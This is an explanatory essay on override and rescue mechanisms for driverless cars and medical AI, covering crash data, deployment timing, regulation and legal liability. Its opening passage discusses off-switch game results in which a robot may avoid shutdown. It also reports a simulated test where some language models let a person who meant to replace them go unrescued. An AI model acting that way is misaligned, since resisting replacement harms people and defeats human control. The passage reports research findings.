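The basic game involves one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot know different things. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may then do best to avoid being switched off, because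 she may stop it without knowing what it knows. Similarly, the controller at Überlingen gave a sensible order without knowing what TCAS had told the other crew.

All these results assume that the machine is trying to do what people want. A machine with a different goal may have reason to resist being stopped, no matter how uncertain it is about what people want. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a simulated test in which language models could prevent the rescue of a person who intended to replace them, and some models did.

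## Must rescue and override mechanisms be in place before deployment?

Regulators require some rescue and override mechanisms before driverless cars carry the public, and leave others until later. If a fleet is already much safer than human drivers, keeping it off the road until it has every mechanism would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the fleet is only slightly safer, waiting can save lives, but only if the company would be slow to add the missing mechanisms after deployment.

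### The case for waiting and the case against it

People who would delay deployment argue that nobody should have to share a street with a machine that no one can stop or reach in an emergency. Engineers can't foresee every way a new system will fail, so people need a way to deal with unexpected failures, especially at the start. A company can only prove that its cars are safer than human drivers by driving them on public roads, and a pedestrian who is run over never agreed to take part. Lifts have alarm buttons and trains have emergency brakes, although both are very safe. A company that can afford thousands of cars can also afford to train fire crews and answer their calls.

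The opposing argument is that more than 40,000 people die in US traffic crashes each year, and if driverless cars would prevent some of those deaths, each month of delay lets more people die. Those deaths matter just as much even though nobody can identify which people would have been saved. Human drivers are allowed on the road even though nobody can stop a drunk driver remotely. On this view, a regulator who holds back a safer car until it has a better override shares responsibility for the deaths in the meantime. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites a neurosurgeon who called the rapid expansion of robotaxis a "public health imperative", but Zipper thinks that conclusion is premature.

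The argument against waiting depends on the cars already being safer than people, so the crash record matters a great deal.

### How driverless fleets compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes by far the most data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. Its cars had about three such serious or fatal crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58.

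The largest independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million of those miles, up to the end of 2024. Until June 2025 companies had to report even very minor collisions to NHTSA, whereas people often don't tell the police about a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the accounts of several hundred crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. There was no clear difference in the rate of crashes with cyclists, but Waymo had only three.

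The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on the benchmark for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is lower than both benchmarks.

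Part of the advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. About half of the 64 Waymos in the independent study had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raises the 28% to 44%, so by this estimate empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's low rate of crashes in which an airbag inflates, because its airbags work whether or not anyone is on board.

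Both comparisons leave out freeways and measure Waymo against an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not by itself make a fleet safe.

The results also apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Jang therefore compared types of crash instead of crash rates, using 828 crashes from all the companies that file reports. A language model classified the crashes using the companies' written accounts. Crashes involving a single vehicle, and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that the software avoids some common human mistakes, but a company's cars could have a small share of these crashes and still crash too often overall. Tesla and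 Zoox therefore cannot use Waymo's record to argue that delaying their own cars leads to more deaths.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 22 per billion miles, which is only about one per 50 million.

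By early 2026 Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gives the company a worse record than the average American driver. Waymo's rate is one death per 64 million miles, compared with one per 80 million for Americans in general.

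Raifman's comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect. It counts a death against the company whenever one of its cars was involved, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. When every vehicle is counted, the human rate is 22 per billion miles, or about 2.8 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's count of two is lower, but with numbers this small, its true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to about two and a half times as high.

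One ambiguous case can change the result. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as it entered a parking lot, ended up in the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a similar death in Dallas, where a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of all fatal crashes involving Waymo would include both, although a human driver in the Waymo's place might have done no better.

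Small numbers also explain some of the disagreement about serious injuries. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, discusses a New York report that put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. A single incident makes up a third of that statistical case. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about a tenth of that of human drivers. The lower estimate is more convincing because it agrees with Waymo's larger dataset and with the independent results on injuries of all kinds.

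Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo's cars covered roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace they would need over eight more years, though a growing fleet will reach 2 billion miles sooner.

### RAND's case for early deployment

The best-known study of whether to delay driverless cars until they are safer dates from 2017, when driverless taxis had barely begun to carry passengers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled policies that would allow the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They ran the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread.

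In the model, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for safer cars in nearly every case over about 15 years, and in every case over about 30 years. The difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives. Slightly safer cars begin preventing deaths at once, and in the model they kept improving while in use.

Waymo still cites Kalra and Groves's RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. If Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes also held for deaths, its cars would already pass RAND's strictest test. But Kalra and Groves were studying how well a car should drive before people use it, and driving ability can take many years to improve. An emergency telephone line or a switch that puts the car in neutral might take months to add, so waiting for one would lead to far fewer deaths than the delays in RAND's model.

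### What a year's wait costs

Suppose people in a region drive a billion miles a year and 12 of them die in crashes, which is close to the US rate. A driverless fleet covering the same distance would have 4 deaths. The fleet lacks a rescue mechanism that would prevent a tenth of those 4.

Keeping the fleet off the road for a year leads to 12 − 4 = 8 more deaths. Running it without the mechanism leads to 0.4 more deaths a year. If the fleet were only slightly safer than human drivers, with 11.5 deaths a year, waiting a year would lead to 0.5 more deaths, and running without the mechanism would lead to 1.15 more a year.

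| Deaths a year with the fleet | Lives lost by waiting one year | Lives lost per year without the mechanism | Extra time without it that would cost as much as waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 20 years |
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 years |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | About 5 months |

The times in the last column start from when the mechanism would have been ready if the company had waited. If the mechanism takes a year to build either way, 11.5 people die during that year if the company deploys its cars at once and adds the mechanism at the end, compared with 12 if it waits. Deploying at once is slightly better even for the worst fleet in the table. Waiting is better only if deploying at once would delay the mechanism by more than about five months.

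Whether to wait therefore depends partly on how companies behave once their cars are in service. Waymo opened its driverless service in San Francisco in 2022, and California's rule that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds took effect in July 2026. Four years without a mechanism would be well under the limit for a fleet with 4 deaths, close to the limit for one with 8, and far over it for one with 11.5.

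A short wait is easier to justify. Delaying the safest fleet in the table by one month would lead to about 0.7 more deaths. The mechanism would prevent that many deaths if the company would otherwise have gone without it for another 20 months. A company that needs only a month to set up an emergency line has little excuse for starting without one.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 4 counts only people who die in crashes, so it leaves out a patient who dies because a stationary car delayed an ambulance. Waymo's comparison would leave out that patient too, because it counts only crashes in which something touches its car. Suppose delayed rescues kill one more person a year and the mechanism would prevent that death. The fleet then has 5 deaths, waiting loses 7 lives, and the mechanism saves 1.4 lives a year, so the limit for the safest fleet falls from 20 years to 5. Officials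 have tied only one death to driverless cars blocking an emergency response, and the evidence for it is weak, so nobody knows whether one a year is realistic.

Averages also hide failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the risk of driving in construction zones, and all of them needed the same correction (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In early April 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

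Suppose a fleet has a one in ten chance each year of a fault that kills 50 people. That adds an average of 5 deaths a year, more than the 4 in the original calculation, but in most years the risk would not show up in the crash record. Companies also update their software often, so a good record with an old version is limited evidence about the next one. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. For such a fault, the most important mechanism is the ability to halt the whole fleet safely. A company can and should build this before deployment, because no one can tell from crash statistics when it will be needed.

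The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. Passengers choose to get into a driverless car, but pedestrians and the patient in the ambulance have no such choice. They did not agree to share the road with human drivers either, so their complaint is specifically about deaths the company could easily have prevented. If someone dies because a firefighter could not move a car, and the company could cheaply have made that possible, telling the family that the fleet prevented eight other deaths is a poor answer. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident for this reason, even though that is not the way to save the most lives.

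Public anger can also lead to deaths. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and one involving Cruise, were enough to reduce confidence and shut down driverless programmes. If the lack of a mechanism adds a 5% chance each year of a scandal that takes the safest fleet off the road for a year, the expected loss is 5% of 8 lives, or 0.4 lives, which is as many as the mechanism would save directly.

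Robotaxis may also lead people to travel more. The safest fleet in the table could cover three times the distance before it had as many deaths as the human drivers it replaced. The fleet with 11.5 deaths would lose its advantage if driving increased by just over 4%.

### When the fallback causes the injury

A mechanism must also do the right thing when it is used. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to clear the lane after that kind of crash, so it pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

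The woman survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Regulators found that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car's fallback was to pull over, which was meant to bring it to a mitigated risk condition. It also needed to determine whether it was safe to move, and it failed to do so. A regulator who had asked only whether the car could pull over after a crash would have missed this problem.

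Staying still after a collision can also be wrong. Understanding AI describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a moving Waymo in November 2025. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. A rule that the car must never move after hitting someone would have protected the woman in San Francisco but kept the teenager trapped.

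After contact with a pedestrian, a car should therefore stay where it is until someone has checked underneath, and that person should be able to get it moved quickly. Cruise's car alerted the company's remote staff but did not wait for their reply. Waiting would have had little downside, because the car had already stopped.

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can cause trouble even when nobody is trapped under it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo seemed to have made a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Nothing hit the Waymo,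 but just over two minutes later an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

These cases show why regulators need to know both whether a fallback worked and where it left the car. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN regulation from April, pointed out a gap in the duty to report fallbacks that fail. Manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or one that came into conflict with other traffic on the way. They might have to report any resulting injury under another provision, but a regulator who learns only of injuries gets no warning from near misses.

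### The UN rules and the safety case

The UN forum voted on 24 June 2026 for two closely related sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as in Europe. The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither set has ended national differences. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. Countries have six months from that date to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

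The global technical regulation has no direct legal force inside a country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), governments are expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, and a government that decides it can't must explain why in writing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

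Both sets of rules rely on three main requirements, which UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists as a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. It says these matter more than strict pass-or-fail tests. The management system covers how the manufacturer finds and controls dangers over the vehicle's life, with regular audits. The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the driving system is safe enough for a stated use.

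A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. A company might claim that a stalled car will not block a fire engine for more than two minutes. To support this, it would have to show that:

- the car detects that it has stalled
- a firefighter can reach the company or unlock the controls
- this still works when the mobile network is down
- fire crews who have never seen the car can do it in time

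Test drives could support the claim about detection, and timed drills with real crews could support the claim about speed. If the company has no evidence for its claim about network failure, the gap is visible before anyone is hurt.

The weakness is that the company itself makes the argument that its system is safe enough. The UN rules require the remaining risk to be reasonable but set no numerical limit, so a manufacturer can argue that the danger is already too small to require a particular override. A regulator must then decide, one company at a time, whether deployment should wait for that override, using evidence that the company chose.

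The required standard of driving may limit the harm from deploying cars without a rescue or override mechanism. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that a car must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than average driving. A fleet with 11.5 deaths, where average drivers would have 12, would probably fail, since a careful driver is rarely drunk or distracted. If authorities apply the standard strictly, they will keep out the fleets whose deployment without such a mechanism would be hardest to defend.

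The rules leave much of the rescue work, including remote assistance, for later. In a paper submitted to the UN group in October 2026, NHTSA (2026) listed "potential chapters" on remote assistance, on dealing with emergency responders, and on behaviour after a crash, which is the subject on which Cruise failed.

### What Britain, California and medical regulators require first

Britain requires a company to have an incident management plan before it runs a commercial pilot service without a safety driver. This makes the company decide in advance who will act when a car breaks down or hits someone. A well-written plan can still fail in difficult conditions, such as at night in the rain, so an authority that wants evidence that the plan works should ask the company to run a drill.

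California relies heavily on companies certifying that they meet its requirements. To get a permit for driverless testing, a company must certify, among other things, that it can communicate with the car remotely. It must also give police and firefighters a plan for contacting the company, disengaging the automated driving system and getting the car off the road. Section 38751 has since added the thirty-second emergency line, and SB 1246 adds the duty to send a technician from July 2028. Certification is quick, but it depends on the company being honest and understanding its own system, and Cruise had a permit when its car dragged the pedestrian.

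The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskiest medical devices much more closely than others before they go on sale. The maker of an implanted defibrillator must provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, usually with evidence that includes tests on patients. The FDA also reviews the programming device doctors use to change the defibrillator's settings, so they have a way to switch off the shocks from the start. Most medical software that uses AI goes through a lighter process, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That comparison may reveal little about whether a nurse can overrule the software on a busy ward. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk medical systems to be designed for human oversight, but those duties do not yet apply.

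| Approval | What must exist first | What comes later or is optional |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety management system, safety case, a fallback that stops the car, data recorder, plans for monitoring | Detailed rules on remote assistance |
| British pilot services | Incident management plan | A deadline for answering emergency calls; manual controls in every car |
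| California permits | Remote communication, a plan for first responders, the emergency line | A technician on request, from July 2028 |
| FDA approval of implanted defibrillators | Evidence that the device and its programmer are safe and effective | Further studies of long-term problems |

Strict review does not catch every fault. In 2007 Medtronic withdrew a defibrillator wire that could fracture, after about 268,000 patients had received it. A fracture could cause needless shocks or prevent needed ones. Some faults appear only after years of use in many patients, or after millions of miles on the road, so no approval process can replace the ability to find and deal with them later.

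### Letting a fleet run while the company adds a mechanism

Regulators can also let a useful machine stay in service and set a deadline for fixing it. The FDA did this with the defibrillators that bystanders use in airports and offices. Manufacturers had been selling them after a lighter review, and between 2005 and 2014 the FDA received about 72,000 reports of failures. In 2015 it began requiring full applications for approval. It let existing devices stay in use in the meantime, because removing them would have left people in cardiac arrest without a defibrillator.

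A transport regulator could similarly let a company keep its current cars on the road but add no more until the missing mechanism works. The existing fleet would keep preventing crashes, and the company would lose money each month until the mechanism was ready. This suits a fleet that has already been shown to be much safer than human drivers, but not a new company with no safety record or a fleet with a fault like Cruise's, which could injure someone else the next day.

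It also requires a regulator who can tell whether the fleet is still safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present US data system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so a regulator cannot calculate a crash rate for any fleet except Waymo's. Requiring every company to report its mileage would take no new technology, and without that data neither side can say how many people would die because of a year's delay.

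## Who is answerable when someone dies after an override, or for want of one?

Someone who carelessly overrides an automated system can be liable for the result, and so can someone who had a duty to step in and didn't. The company that built or ran the system may share the liability or bear all of it. A criminal court can punish a person whose conduct was bad enough. The victim's family can also claim money from someone who was negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care, or from the manufacturer of a defective product. An employer usually pays for its employees' negligence at work.

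The details vary by country, but liability generally falls as follows.

| What the person did | Automated vehicle | Medical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode and was wrong | The person who took control, if careless; the manufacturer, if its design contributed | The doctor, if the decision was unreasonable, and usually the employer |
| Overrode and was right | Nobody for the override; the company may still answer for the fault that made it necessary | Nobody, though a jury may blame the doctor if the patient dies anyway |
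| Should have overridden but did not | A driver with a duty to supervise, sometimes with the manufacturer | The doctor; sometimes the developer |
| Had no means to override | The company that built or runs the vehicle | The hospital, insurer or developer, if it was at fault |

### A foot on the accelerator

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system that leaves the driver responsible for driving. NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged the system, but data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

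The Tesla driver now faces a manslaughter charge for the Texas crash. Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash* reports that investigators found searches on his phone such as "tesla fsd too timid". Avila's family has sued him for negligence and Tesla for defective design.

Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) explains that in Tesla's older Autopilot system, pressing the accelerator overrides only the function that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Automatic steering, collision warnings and emergency braking stay on, so the word "overrode" does not necessarily mean that the driver had switched everything off. It is not clear whether the newer system works the same way.

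This partial override was central to *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee paid a $1,000 fine and settled separately with the victims' side.

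Tesla argued that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash because McGee had overridden it, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she reasoned McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

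In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it.

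Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports the appeal, lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the company would still owe about $170 million.

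### The firefighter who takes the wheel

Under Britain's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, an authorised person, such as a firefighter, who takes manual control of a pilot vehicle "assumes liability for that vehicle's movements" until someone else takes over. A firefighter who hands the car to a colleague should check that the colleague is authorised. If the firefighter hands it back to the automated driving system instead, they must follow the set procedure and try to confirm that it worked. While the car drives itself, the company running the pilot, the insurer or both may be liable.

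Suppose a stalled car is blocking a fire engine. If a firefighter leaves it there and someone dies in the fire, the company has to explain why its car was in the way. If she reverses it into a cyclist, she has to account for the collision as the driver. Waiting for the company is therefore legally safer for her than moving the car, but more dangerous for the people in the building. If she moves the car safely, nobody has a claim against her, and the company may still be answerable for the obstruction, as it will be under the fines in California's SB 1246.

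Her legal risk is smaller than the guidance suggests. Guidance cannot change the law of negligence, under which a driver is normally liable only for driving carelessly, and a court would take the emergency into account. Her employer would usually pay any damages. Firefighters accept the same kind of liability whenever they drive a fire engine through a red light, although they have trained on that vehicle.

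The guidance contains none of this reassurance, and a firefighter deciding in seconds will act on what she thinks the rule is. There is no evidence yet on whether the omission makes British crews hesitate. In Dallas, Deputy Constable Banda offered to move the Waymo himself, so fear of liability doesn't seem to have stopped him.

### When the law excuses the person from watching

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in the car and able to take control but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. This person does not commit an offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the user-in-charge is not guilty of causing death by dangerous driving. The company responsible for how the car drives is the "authorised self-driving entity", which a public register must identify,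 according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau.

The immunity runs out if the car asks the person to take over and they do not do so in time. Suppose the car allows ten seconds:

- If it causes a crash after eight seconds, the user-in-charge is immune.
- If it causes a crash after twelve seconds, the user-in-charge can be guilty as its driver, unless the car also failed to deal safely with the lack of a response, as the rules require.
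- If the user takes over after six seconds and cannot avoid a crash that the car has set up, the immunity still applies, provided that they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

The last rule protects a person whose override fails despite reasonable care. It would not protect someone who took over and floored the accelerator.

Anyone relying on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time to take over had not expired. Their proof may depend on data held by the company. The immunity applies only to criminal offences and does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised. The act will not be fully in force until late 2027.

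### The safety driver in Tempe

A safety driver in a test car is in the opposite legal position, because their whole job is to watch the road. In March 2018 Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car approached at 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene.

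Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact. Stopping from 45 mph takes about two and a half seconds of hard braking, so she looked up too late to stop. She might well have stopped in time if she had been watching the road.

The NTSB identified the safety driver's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

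NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash only a matter of time. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

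The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame to protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

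Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had working controls and a clear duty, and she looked away. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because supervising a self-driving car makes them sleepier and less attentive. It had also removed two protections against her lapses, the second employee and the emergency braking. Punishing her did nothing to make another company keep those protections. The Tempe court had only one defendant, so it could not divide the blame as the Benavides jury did between McGee and Tesla.

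### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the software

Doctors are also the people closest to the decision. In the US, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor about its product's risks generally doesn't have to warn the patient, which leaves much of the responsibility with the doctor. Malpractice law has traditionally compared a doctor's decision with standard care, so some legal scholars feared it would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

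In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system. The system recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

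In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the US public, the German public and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
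|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the US public rated either dose about 1.2 points higher when the software supported it, and rated the standard dose 0.7 points higher than the unusual one. By 2023 these effects had shrunk to about 0.4 and 0.3. Giving the standard dose against the software's advice did not clearly protect a doctor. In 2020, participants rated a doctor who did this slightly below one who followed the software and gave the unusual dose.

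People also tend to blame a radiologist more for missing something that the software found. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to figures from AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 73% held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed if AI had flagged it, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. The share fell from 73% to 49% when participants learned that half of the software's flags were false alarms.

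The radiologist's working method also affected whether mock jurors assigned blame. In a 2026 study by the same team, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, jurors considered two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after AI had flagged it, 75% blamed the radiologist, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real outcomes, because real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial.

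These results give a radiologist a reason to accept a flag she thinks is wrong. Dismissing it could lead to a lawsuit if she is mistaken, while an unnecessary second scan rarely would. The patient bears the cost of that scan, along with any radiation and worry.

Fear of liability can also discourage doctors from using AI. A doctor who believes that courts favour standard care may reject an unusual recommendation even if it suits the patient better. She may not consult the software at all, because a flag she dismisses becomes evidence against her. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality that AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing one without AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer care, suggests that without clear law,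 doctors prefer to use AI to confirm their work rather than improve it.

A doctor gains little legally by correctly overriding medical software. If the patient recovers, nobody sues and the software's mistake may never come to light, but if the patient dies of something else, a jury may still blame her for ignoring the software.

No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a doctor was negligent for overruling an AI recommendation, or for failing to. The best-known medical case, over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, mainly concerns what an insurer promised its customers. Until there are rulings, doctors have to guess how a court would judge either choice.

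### Remote assistants and people without controls

Phil Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have found a way for nobody to be accountable. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, makes the argument with an imaginary tram-like vehicle whose only driving task is to stop and go at traffic lights. A driver on board who accelerates through a red light and hits someone is clearly responsible. Koopman then changes one thing at a time:

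1. The driver moves to a remote office and watches by video.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. Software handles most lights, while the remote driver supervises.
4. The remote driver connects only when the software asks whether a light is red or green.
5. The answer goes into a machine-learning system, which almost always moves the vehicle when the answer is "green".
6. The company renames the remote driver an "assistant".

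The last step makes no technical change, but it lets the company say that no human was driving. Koopman thinks the person's responsibility should not disappear at any point in the sequence. He argues that anyone whose advice is likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety should owe a duty of care to other road users. Under that rule, the Austin agent who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals would owe that duty.

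If no human was negligent, victims have to bring a product liability claim, which Koopman considers expensive and harder to win. *Benavides* illustrates the expense. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Koopman goes too far in suggesting that companies are immune from negligence claims. US law also allows people to sue a company for its own negligence, for example in training its staff. But a victim would find it easier to prove that an agent gave a wrong answer than that a whole training programme was inadequate.

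Waymo says its assistants give advice and support while the automated driving system makes all real-time driving decisions. That description at least keeps an assistant who saw a few seconds of video from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Koopman's duty of care could expose the assistant to blame unless the company has to pay for the assistant's mistakes. The law should therefore treat the assistant's error as the company's, wherever the assistant works and whether or not the company employs them directly.

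Bystanders who have no way to move a car are not liable for failing to move it. The people least able to override an AI decision can also have the hardest claims to prove. The family of a patient who died in a delayed ambulance could sue the company, but they would have to prove that the delay caused the death, which is often impossible. A patient whom software wrongly ranks as less urgent has a similar problem, and may not know that software was involved.

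### The manufacturers' reply

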